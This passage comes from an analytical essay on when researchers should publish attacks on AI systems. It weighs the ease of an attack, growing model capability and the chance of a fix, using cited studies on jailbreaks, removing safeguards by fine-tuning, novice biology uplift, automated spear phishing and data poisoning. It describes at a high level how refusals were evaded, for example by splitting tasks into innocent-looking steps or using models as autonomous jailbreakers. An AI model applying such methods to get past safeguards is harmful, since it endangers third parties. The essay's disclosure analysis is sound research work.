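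Secrecy can also delay the discovery of a mistake. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins seemed not to work against it. This limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did work against the toxin.

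Lermen wanted to show how far such agents had come, and perhaps persuade developers to release models more carefully. He also repeated that the material was already public. This is a good answer for jailbreaks, because the people who want them already know they exist. It would be much weaker for a kind of misuse that nobody had publicly discussed.

### The rule for a whole field

A researcher who accepts all of this might still say that another team will publish the attack within months. Shevlane and Dafoe answer with their rule about choosing a policy for the whole field. Suppose five teams have devised the same attack. Each team reasons, correctly, that one of the other four is likely to publish, so its own paper will add very little harm. All five then publish, and together they cause harm that a shared rule could have prevented.

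Shevlane and Dafoe also worry about small steps, which add up in the same way. If each of 100 successive papers brings the next step forward by two days, the last step arrives more than six months early, though no author did more than Lermen's reader accused Lermen of doing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper's whole line of research, not just the paper. Some people objected to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 because the model's text was hard to steer and so of little use for disinformation. Other models, including Grover, soon began to overcome this weakness by letting users specify details such as a headline.

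The rule doesn't always favour secrecy. Someone choosing a policy for the whole field might well choose openness, as many computer security researchers did when they chose to publish software flaws after giving the maker time to prepare a fix.

A harder problem is that some teams will ignore any agreement, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "defector problem". The teams that hold back then miss out on credit and on colleagues' scrutiny of their work, and another team publishes the attack anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, answer that even a delay may be worthwhile if it gives people time to build defences, though this holds only if somebody uses the time.

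Scientists have occasionally managed such agreements. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. But those scientists depended on laboratories and funding, while many people who write jailbreaks have no employer, journal or funder who could hold them to an agreement.

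A field-wide rule of restraint can do only so much against easy attacks, because it binds only researchers. If only research teams are likely to devise an attack, restraint across the field could keep it out of criminals' hands for years. If hobbyists and criminals are devising it too, no policy for researchers will stop them, and any estimate of what would have happened anyway should include their discoveries. The ease argument therefore still holds under a field-wide rule if it is based on what attackers will build, but not if it is based on what other researchers will publish.

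### What defenders learn from an easy attack

Publishing an easy attack does less good as well as less harm, because defenders can also find it themselves. If a student could build it in a weekend, the developer's own testers probably could too, and they would then learn little from the paper.

A simple formula shows what follows. Let *L* be the harm that a publication would do if attackers had no other way of getting the knowledge, and *B* the benefit if defenders had no other way. If attackers would have got it anyway with probability *a*, and defenders with probability *d*, then roughly

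net benefit = (1 − *d*)*B* − (1 − *a*)*L*.

According to the ease argument, *a* is close to 1, so the second term is small. But an attack that is easy for everyone also makes *d* large. In an invented case where *B* is 60 and *L* is 100, publication does a net harm of 40 if neither side would otherwise have the knowledge. If each side would have had it anyway with probability 0.9, publication still does a net harm of 4. Ease makes publication worthwhile here only if attackers are sufficiently more likely than defenders to have the knowledge anyway. With *a* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.5, publication has a net benefit of 20.

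Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that attackers are usually ahead. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so where they are the defenders, they may be the most likely to discover an attack themselves. A warning about one flaw is valuable if the system has many hidden flaws, but redundant if there is one obvious way to misuse it.

Some jailbreak researchers make the same complaint. In 2025 one of them urged colleagues to avoid new jailbreaks by default, because the field had turned into a contest for slightly higher success rates. Everyone already knew that role-playing and unusual encodings could get past a model's training, so researchers learned nothing from another example of either. They were still testing defences with the search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, and mostly ignoring its slightly improved successors. On this view, a worthwhile paper would break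 a defence that people believed to be robust, or examine a new kind of system. Some colleagues replied that routine work trains newcomers, who may later find something important. That may well be true, but newcomers can get the training without anyone publishing working attacks.

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2001, when an Australian team reported that a mouse virus it had altered killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues recount that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and concluded that the team should never have attempted the work. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough against an altered smallpox virus and prompted work on drugs. Both reactions are reasonable, and a result that specialists could have predicted can still change what other people do.

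The most useful thing a paper reports is sometimes how easy the attack is. Meta's engineers presumably knew that further training could weaken a model's refusals, but many of the people who decide whether to release such models did not know that one engineer with less than $200 could remove nearly all of those refusals. Defenders can know about a weakness for years without funding a fix, and a cheap demonstration may change that. Publishing the cost and results is usually enough to have this effect, so this benefit is a better reason for a partial release than for a full one.

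New attacks on known weaknesses can also be useful as test material. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that nearly all public collections of jailbreaks target undefended models, so a defence that resists them has faced only attacks written without knowledge of it. The study collected prompts written to defeat particular defences. These would be of limited use to a criminal, since only 7% of those that beat one defended model also worked when tried once on a second model behind the same defence. The collection is available to researchers on request. In the formula, *B* is real and *L* is small here, and the argument for sharing the collection would hold even if the prompts had been hard to write.

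### The unilateralist's curse

All these estimates are uncertain, and researchers who know of the same attack will disagree about them. Whether the attack becomes public then depends on the most optimistic researcher. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether the step would do good. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, one researcher who misjudges the effects can publish an attack when doing so is harmful.

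Their model gives each of *N* people an estimate equal to the true value of the step plus a random error. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of mistaking it for positive, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose that researchers' errors in judging the value of publishing follow a bell curve, and that publishing is harmful by one standard deviation of that error. A single researcher has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. With four researchers, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. With ten it is 82%, and with 20 it is 97%.

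An easy attack puts more people in this position. If a method took a large team a year to develop, that team may be the only one that has it, and then the curse does not arise. If it took one student a weekend, 20 groups may have it, and the group that most underestimates the harm will decide for the rest. *Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) raises the same worry about creating a relative of smallpox in the laboratory, which may go ahead even if only one scientist in 100 is willing to do it.

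Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could first compare their evidence and reasoning, although this may mean revealing the attack. They could take a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and abide by the likely result. Or each could reason like a careful bidder at an auction, who knows that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. A researcher's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, and their holding back is evidence that the researcher is too optimistic. In one version of the model, where the value of acting is as likely to be positive as negative, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

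Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise an obvious objection to the proposal, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that acting alone has usually done more good than harm, and that anyone who wants a person to hold back should point to specific harms. One of its readers adds that Bostrom and colleagues' model assumes everyone acts for the common good, but many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what they revealed.

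A company whose product has an embarrassing weakness has its own reasons to vote against publication, so a researcher imagining a vote should give that company's view less weight. But researchers have interests too. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose to withhold. This bias makes each researcher more likely to publish wrongly, so the real probabilities of wrongful publication may be higher than the model's.

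*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that, contrary to common belief, the curse doesn't afflict every group whose members can act alone, because people who understand their situation can allow for it. However, they all need to do so. If one team out of 20 resolves never to publish and the other 19 carry on as before, the chance that the harmful attack comes out falls only from 97% to 96%. If ten teams hold back, it is still 82%. With only three teams, one team's restraint lowers the chance from 40% to 29%. A cautious researcher can therefore do the most about an attack that only a few others have devised, and very little alone once many have.

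## The case that a more capable AI system changes the answer

In the invented example of an easy attack, 2,500 people could build it alone and 2,700 could use it with the paper. Those figures take people's abilities as fixed and ignore how much damage each attacker does. Better AI systems could change both. People who argue that such systems overturn the ease argument usually make three claims at once:

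- **Severity:** the same attack does more harm when the model behind it can do more.
- **Bottleneck:** getting past a model's safeguards gains an attacker little while the model only repeats what a web search would give, but a great deal once the model supplies expertise the attacker lacks.
- **Assistance:** a capable model helps unskilled people apply what they read in a paper.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Severity increases the harm each attacker does but not the number of attackers, while assistance increases the number of people who can use a publication. The bottleneck claim is narrower because it concerns only jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.

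### The same attack on a stronger model

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, have tested part of the severity claim. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from open-weight models of many sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They used two methods that other researchers had already published. One briefly retrains the model on examples of compliance, as Lermen's team did in 2023, and the other edits the parameters directly.

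They measured each model before and after. For knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and computer security, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. For willingness, they counted how many openly dangerous questions the model answered. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

A model that knows a great deal but refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers everything but knows nothing.

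On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while the altered models' scores increased with size. At 95% compliance, the smallest Llama model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards its safety gap, which widened with size in both families.

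The product probably understates the growth in knowledge. Random guessing among four answers scores 25%, so the smallest model was 30 points above chance and the largest was 60 points above. But a multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model could guide anyone through a dangerous project, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure is too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. The study is good evidence that the same attack releases more knowledge from a larger model, but only indirect evidence about harm.

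The attack barely changed between models. The team used the same 51 training examples for every size of Llama, although it had to compress the largest model to fit on its eight graphics processors. A researcher who published such a method in 2023, and judged it by what that year's models could do, was also publishing an attack on later models. Nobody can take back a published paper, so the harm it adds depends on every model the attack will work on.

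FAR.AI released its toolkit, which outsiders can extend to new models and ways of removing safeguards. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the organisation argues that a standard set of attacks led to better defences in image recognition, and hopes the toolkit will do the same for AI safeguards. The two removal methods it includes were already public, so it mainly makes them more convenient to use, but it will do so for stronger models too.

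Severity alone does not refute the ease argument, because a publication that adds no attackers adds no harm, even if each attacker can do ten times as much damage. But researchers can rarely show that the number of added attackers is zero, and a small error in their estimate matters more when each one can do more damage.

### When the safeguards become the obstacle

Even an excellent jailbreak of a company's best model helps an attacker only to the extent that the unlocked model is more useful than the attacker's next best alternative. When Anthropic measures how useful its model is for planning a biological attack, it compares the model with the internet, the most accessible alternative. Another alternative is an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has already removed.

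By mid-2025, models were well ahead of web search on difficult biology questions. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some worked with several leading models and others with the internet alone, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

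Yet a published jailbreak would have helped these novices very little. Almost 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The bottleneck claim therefore holds only if the safeguards work and the model can provide scarce knowledge. A jailbreak is most useful to criminals when it defeats strong safeguards on a very capable model, and such a jailbreak is also likely to be harder to find.

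An attacker may lack more than expertise. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. Half had only the internet. The others also had leading models with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off, so they already had much of what a jailbreak would have given them. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

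The models did help along the way. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group got that far. Across all the tasks together, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

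These results are already old for this purpose. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. The models scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. They also did well on multi-step tasks, though those results were less conclusive. The trial by Hong and colleagues is still a good reason not to equate test scores with laboratory success, but it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

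Fraud, blackmail and hacking don't require a laboratory. A model that can write the messages and operate the software can do most of the work itself, so safeguards can become the main obstacle to these crimes much sooner than to attacks that do require one.

### Help with following a paper

The assistance claim is that a capable model helps people use published attacks they could not use on their own. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this extends the "Goldilocks zone" to less skilled attackers. The claim sounds likely, since explaining papers and writing code from them are among the most common uses of models, but the direct evidence is mixed.

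In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, every participant received the key scientific paper. The group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it 0.582, which is no measurable difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped with searching the literature, which having the paper made unnecessary. If so, the paper and the model were substitutes, and someone who had one gained little from the other. The assistance claim, however, requires each to make the other more useful. The result is only weak evidence against that claim, because it comes from a single task, the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

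*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a small experiment that points the other way. Black, an expert, had spent several weeks showing that further training could partly undo a safety measure in a specialised biology model. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the result by giving a coding agent the relevant papers and supervising it for a weekend, at a cost of about $760. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused. It could also use training code that another team had published since Black's work, and without a control group there is no way to tell how much of the time saved was due to the agent and how much to that code. Lukosiute's engineering experience also makes this a poor test of what a complete beginner could do, and the improvement on data the model had not been trained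 on was too small to be statistically reliable.

This experiment also counts against withholding, because keeping the data private did little to stop the attack. Black's team had deliberately not released its dataset, but the agent found that it was missing and, on Lukosiute's instruction, assembled a similar one from public records. The published code had, however, made the attack easier to repeat.

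Righetti and colleagues justified publication on the grounds that other public models already did better at the tasks most relevant to misuse, so the altered model gave attackers nothing new. They also sent a draft to AI companies and government institutes and offered to delay publication. Because their reasoning was about severity, not how easy the attack was, it would have to change if someone released a much stronger biology model with the same kind of safety measure.

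### When the model can devise the attack

AI becoming more capable is also a reason not to withhold an attack. If a model can devise the attack unaided, anyone with access to the model can get it, so withholding the paper protects almost no one.

When Lermen described his Llama 3 agent in 2024, he defended publishing by remarking that barriers to entry would fall as models got stronger. Only the first of his two examples supports that defence. In it, a user asks a model to build the software that turns it into an agent. Withholding such software then achieves little, because the model can write it. In the second, the user gives the model a paper on removing safeguards and asks it to apply the method to itself. This example counts against publishing, because the user needs the paper unless the model could have worked out the method alone.

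The invented example shows how much depends on this. There are still 10,000 people willing to misuse the attack.

| | Little help from AI | AI mainly helps people follow papers | AI devises attacks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could build it alone | 2,500 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Could use it with the paper | 2,700 | 8,000 | 9,200 |
| Attackers added by the paper | 200 | 5,000 | 200 |

If AI mainly helps people follow papers, the paper adds 25 times as many attackers as before. If AI devises attacks itself, the paper adds the same 200 as at the start, although far more people now have the attack.

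The harm from publishing also depends on how much damage each attacker can do. Suppose a stronger model lets each attacker do ten times as much. The paper then adds as much harm as 50,000 of the original attackers in the middle column and 2,000 in the last. So even where AI devises attacks itself, publishing does ten times the harm it did when AI gave little help. This is a small share of the total harm because 9,000 people would have had the attack anyway, but the harm publishing adds should be judged by its amount. Publishing becomes safer than before only if the number of added attackers falls faster than the harm each one does rises.

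Applying a method is usually easier than inventing it, so a model will probably be able to carry out many attacks from a paper before it can devise them itself. If so, the harm from publishing will rise as models improve, then fall once they no longer need the paper. How long this takes could vary a great deal between attacks. It may already be over for a simple jailbreak but have barely begun for a method that took specialists a year to develop.

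Deanonymisation may be passing through this stage quickly. Li tried to identify the scientists in 24 interviews and identified six, getting round the models' refusals by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews from the same collection without that trick and identified nine, though neither team could fully verify its matches. The two teams used different methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that models had improved. But keeping Li's trick secret would have protected few people for long.

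The table's last column may also be too pessimistic about unskilled attackers, because beginners get less out of a model than it can do. On a molecular biology test used by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 0.49, while novices with access to models scored 0.25. The novices often failed to get the best answer from the model, or didn't trust it when they did. A paper can close part of this gap by telling people what to ask for. Agents that carry out a whole task from one instruction will close more of it, because the user has fewer chances to make mistakes.

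An attacker who wants a model's help with a jailbreak faces a further difficulty, because a model will help only if its safeguards have already failed or never existed. In practice, the attacker can use a different model from the target. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found that some models can plan and carry out jailbreaks of others without supervision, which makes jailbreaking cheap for people with no expertise. This supports the opposite inference for ordinary jailbreaks, but it leaves open how well such automated attacks work against the best-protected models.

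### Phishing for four cents

Some attacks that were easy long before AI have still changed. Anybody can write a fraudulent email, but the time it took to research each victim used to limit personalised phishing.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mostly around universities, into four groups. The participants had agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing. The researchers emailed them links that led only to a survey and recorded how many people clicked.

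| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

For the automated emails, an AI agent looked up each person online and wrote a profile, which was accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. A model then wrote a message based on that person's work and interests.

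With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for humans and AI could easily differ by 20 percentage points. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the experts' 24 emails, and 72% of those recipients clicked, compared with only about 38% of the rest. The experts had written one message to suit many academic fields, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. The study is therefore better evidence that automated phishing works than that it exactly matches human skill.

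The difference in cost is much larger. Researching and writing a comparable email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, while the automated version cost about four cents in model fees.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated when a criminal would profit from building such a tool. Their own took about 260 hours, which they valued at $16,120. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, for want of data on criminals, borrowed from marketing the rate at which clicks lead to sales. At the middle rate of 2.35%, and with labour at the global average wage, the expected profit on each email is

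0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 − $0.09 ≈ $1.63,

where 0.538 is the unrounded click rate and nine cents covers the model, the sending address and a minute of work. The tool pays for itself after about 9,900 targets. At the highest rate they considered it takes about 2,800, and at the lowest about 46,000. For large campaigns they estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. These sums depend heavily on the borrowed rates, and they leave out the work of turning a click into money, so the real profits are probably lower.

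By the same calculation, a criminal with 500 targets would lose money building the tool, since 500 emails bring in only about $800, but would profit immediately from a free copy. This is a good reason for Heiding and colleagues to have withheld the source code and their final instructions to the model, even though phishing methods are already widely known. The protection will weaken as coding agents reduce the 260 hours needed to build the tool.

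A jailbreak would have added almost nothing to the phishing attack. The models often refused requests that openly mentioned phishing, but the researchers got around the refusals with very little effort, because a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one mainly in the sender's intent. Automated phishing is more dangerous because one person can now reach thousands of victims individually. Neither the bottleneck claim nor the difficulty of the attack explains this increase in danger.

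The same models can also help to stop such emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 381 emails for suspicion. It flagged about 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to be sure that false alarms would be rare in a real inbox. OpenAI's GPT-4o did far worse, catching 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment. Screening a thousand emails cost between $3 and $9, so the defence is affordable for an email provider or employer that chooses to run it.

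Victims of deanonymisation have no such filter, because they published the evidence themselves, often years ago. Lermen and colleagues say that their models relied on the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference was the cost. In one test they linked forum accounts to professional profiles while keeping 99% of the matches correct. At that standard, an older statistical method found 0.1% of the true matches. Searching with AI-written summaries found 4.4%, and adding a model that reasoned about the likeliest candidates raised this to 45.1%. A plan that achieves little with one model may therefore become a serious attack with the next.

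## The case that the chance of a fix matters more than difficulty

Carlini argues that researchers should decide when to publish an attack based on how much defenders can do about it. Defenders can filter out phishing, for example, but can do little about deanonymisation. In his 2024 essay, he ranks flaws by how hard they are to fix and gives much less attention to how hard an attack is to build.

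Carlini puts flaws like a programming error on a website at one end of the range. The developers can correct the code on their own server, and the attack then works on nobody. Publishing before they do so mainly helps attackers, so the researcher should wait. He puts a break in a widely used cipher such as AES at the other end. Engineers could design a replacement, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with the old cipher could still read them. While the researcher waits, more people encrypt data with the broken cipher. Carlini would therefore publish at once, perhaps after warning a few of the most exposed users.

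Carlini's advice can contradict the ease argument. Suppose a teenager could find the website error in an afternoon. The ease argument implies that publishing it today adds little harm. He would still wait, because a few weeks of silence do little harm and the fix then protects everyone.

He admits that other considerations matter. He writes that maybe a researcher shouldn't publish an exploit if doing so would get somebody killed, but that keeping quiet might lead to more deaths later, and he doesn't resolve the dilemma.

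### What a fix can reach

Companies can fix some flaws without removing their cause. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment it might write next, but it computes all those scores from a much shorter list of numbers. With enough sets of scores, an outsider can work out the list's length and reconstruct most of the layer that turns it into scores. Companies can't change the linear algebra behind this, but they could change the programming interface features that the attack also needed, which let customers inspect and adjust the scores.

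The team told every vulnerable service it knew of, got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A fix can also stop one attack without removing the weakness it exploits. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 pieces of its training data for about $200. They discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI blocked the attack. The underlying problem is that models memorise training data and can be pushed into repeating it, which the researchers described as "much harder to understand and to patch" in their blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (quoted in SecurityWeek). Very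 different attacks might exploit the same problem.

Carlini's rule supports both waiting and publishing here. The team waited until OpenAI had time to block the attack, then published to warn other developers against training models on private data. Most jailbreaks call for similar treatment, because a developer can usually block a particular prompt much sooner than it can remove the weakness that made the prompt work.

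Data poisoning was harder to fix because many people had to act. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, a share that had often been enough for earlier attacks. The remedy is to publish a hash of each image with its address, so that anyone downloading the collection can detect changed images. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing.

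The team told the maintainers of all ten collections it had studied, and added the check to the most popular download program. Six of the ten adopted it. In his essay, Carlini describes this as a fix that arrived before publication, which is an overstatement because four collections did not adopt the check. He also gives a better reason for publishing: no single maintainer could fix poisoning as a category, so everyone who trains on web data needed to know about it. He had used the same reasoning years earlier, when he and a colleague reported flaws in browser extensions to each extension's developers, then published because other developers were going to repeat the mistake.

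A fix also depends on someone receiving the report. When Carlini wrote the essay, a flaw he had found in Malaysia's immigration system had gone unreported for several months because he couldn't find anyone to tell. Outsiders who find jailbreaks often have the same problem, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

### The Berkeley enrolment system

One of Carlini's cases doesn't fit his rule. As a first-year student at the University of California, Berkeley, he found that he could change another student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. He could have combined this with a flaw in the university's email program to send every student a message that withdrew them from the university when they opened it.

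The flaws were a common type that programmers know how to fix. But the website was a front end for an old telephone enrolment system, and everyone who had built it had left. Carlini kept quiet about the flaws for four years.

Carlini's rule required him to publish immediately if the flaw counted as unfixable, and if it counted as fixable, he was waiting for a fix that nobody was in a position to make. The ease argument would also have favoured publishing, since a first-year student had found the flaw. Yet silence was clearly the better choice. Carlini knew that the attack would be trivial once public and that a fix would take a long time. Most importantly, he thought that publishing sooner would not reduce the harm, because students couldn't stop using the system and no other university was likely to adopt it.

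His rule therefore needs an extra condition, because publishing an unfixable flaw protects people only if they can leave the system or avoid joining it. People who learn that a cipher is broken can stop encrypting new files with it, but a Berkeley student had to enrol even after being warned.

### Glaze and the people already exposed

Carlini wrote the essay in reply to Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who had criticised him on a public chat server. Zhao's group makes Glaze, a program that makes faint changes to artists' images to spoil any AI model trained on them. Carlini had helped write a paper showing how to defeat Glaze.

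Zhao's group could improve Glaze, but the improvements wouldn't protect images that artists had already posted. Anyone could save those images and wait for an attack to appear. Carlini's team sent the group a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a new version of Glaze, because every day more artists might post images believing that Glaze protected them.

Carlini's case for publishing an unfixable flaw relies partly on the attack being easy to build. Critics can object that the paper also helped people exploit the images already online. To answer them, he has to argue that somebody would have broken the protection anyway, and he does call the attack "quite simple".

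A rough calculation shows how much. Let *E* be the number of people already exposed who cannot withdraw, *J* the number who would join later but would stay away if warned, and *q* the probability that attackers would discover the attack without the publication. If the researcher keeps quiet, the expected number of victims is *q*(*E* + *J*). If the researcher publishes, it is *E*. Publishing is therefore better when

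*q* > *E* / (*E* + *J*).

Suppose that 1,000 artists have posted protected images and another 1,000 will do so unless warned. Publishing is better if attackers are more than 50% likely to discover the attack anyway. If 9,000 more artists would post, that threshold falls to 10%. If the attack is so easy that *q* is 0.9, publishing is better as long as the warning stops at least 112 artists from posting. In the Berkeley case *J* was zero, so no value of *q* could have justified publishing.

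The formula counts every victim equally and assumes that attackers exploit everyone they can. It also ignores timing, even though artists benefit if their images stay safe for another five years.

### HAWK, which nobody was using yet

At the opposite extreme, HAWK had no users. It was a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers had entered it in a US government competition for signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review.

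Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, worked with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find a much faster attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For HAWK-512, one of the two versions proposed for real use, the attack cut the estimated work of recovering a key from 2¹⁵⁰ basic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too much for anyone to carry out. The attack was practical only against HAWK-256, a small version the designers had provided as a target. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code could break HAWK-256 in under four hours on one large server but rejected the full-size versions.

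Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it, with the code, on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its security by doubling its parameters, but they said this would make it uncompetitive. HAWK's main attraction had been its efficiency, which the larger parameters would have reduced.

How hard the attack was to discover is debatable. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a person reached similar results later the same week. A preprint dated 17 July already described a weaker attack produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The weakness would therefore probably have stayed hidden for less time than the $100,000 suggests.

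Nobody relied on HAWK, so *E* was zero, and Anthropic was right to publish the attack even if nobody else would have found it for decades. Someone who considered only difficulty might have worried more about publishing this attack, which cost $100,000 to find, than about publishing a weekend project, even though this attack could hurt nobody.

The decision would have been much harder if HAWK had been in use. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains that a broken signature scheme lets attackers forge new messages but, unlike a broken cipher, doesn't reveal old secrets. Replacing the scheme would stop the harm, so signatures are closer to the fixable end of Carlini's range than AES, which he uses as an example. But the article's author, who advises organisations on such changes, estimates that most of his clients would need years to replace an algorithm, and that some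 of their hardware could never be updated. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a system in use, and leaves the question for academia, government and industry to answer together.

### Unfixable flaws that endanger bystanders

The hardest case for Carlini's rule is an unfixable flaw whose misuse could be catastrophic. Suppose an open-weight model could really help someone build a biological weapon, and its safeguards resist every known method of removal until a researcher discovers one that works. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the flaw is as unfixable as a broken cipher, and the simple rule favours publishing at once.

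But the people in danger are mostly bystanders who have never used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by giving it up. A warning could still help by persuading developers not to release the next such model, but Lermen's team judged in 2023 that publishing the attack's cost and results was enough for that. Publishing the method too would give attackers something they lacked and protect almost nobody. Developers who need the details to build better safeguards can get them privately.

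When so much is at stake, even a small doubt about the ease argument matters. Suppose that the chance *q* of attackers finding the method themselves is 95%, that publishing makes this certain, and that the attack would kill a million people. Publishing then adds 50,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, but no researcher could estimate *q* precisely enough to rule out a value of 95%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a method that is already public, such as the retraining that works on today's ordinary open-weight models, because *q* is already 1.

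Shevlane and Dafoe treat the lack of a fix as a reason against publishing. Their examples include research on vaccine-resistant viruses and on uranium enrichment. They argue that publishing more nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not defend their own, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

This looks like the reverse of Carlini's conclusion because he has different victims in mind. Most of them are users who can abandon a product once they know it is broken, whereas the victims considered here cannot opt out of an epidemic or a war.

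Some flaws can be fixed, but only at considerable expense. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was for owners to give up master keys and replace their locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. He came from computer security, where researchers expect a fix to follow publication.

### Weaknesses in social life

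Many attacks that use AI systems exploit habits that people have good reason to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful and deeply ingrained habit that no software update can remove.

Automatic detection would be one remedy, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that it might require someone to monitor private calls, pay for a great deal of computing, and put up with false alarms about genuine callers. Another remedy is to warn the public, but people who learn to doubt what they hear and read may start to doubt things that are true. Computer security researchers often say that publication lets users decide for themselves, but this is of little use to people who have no good options.

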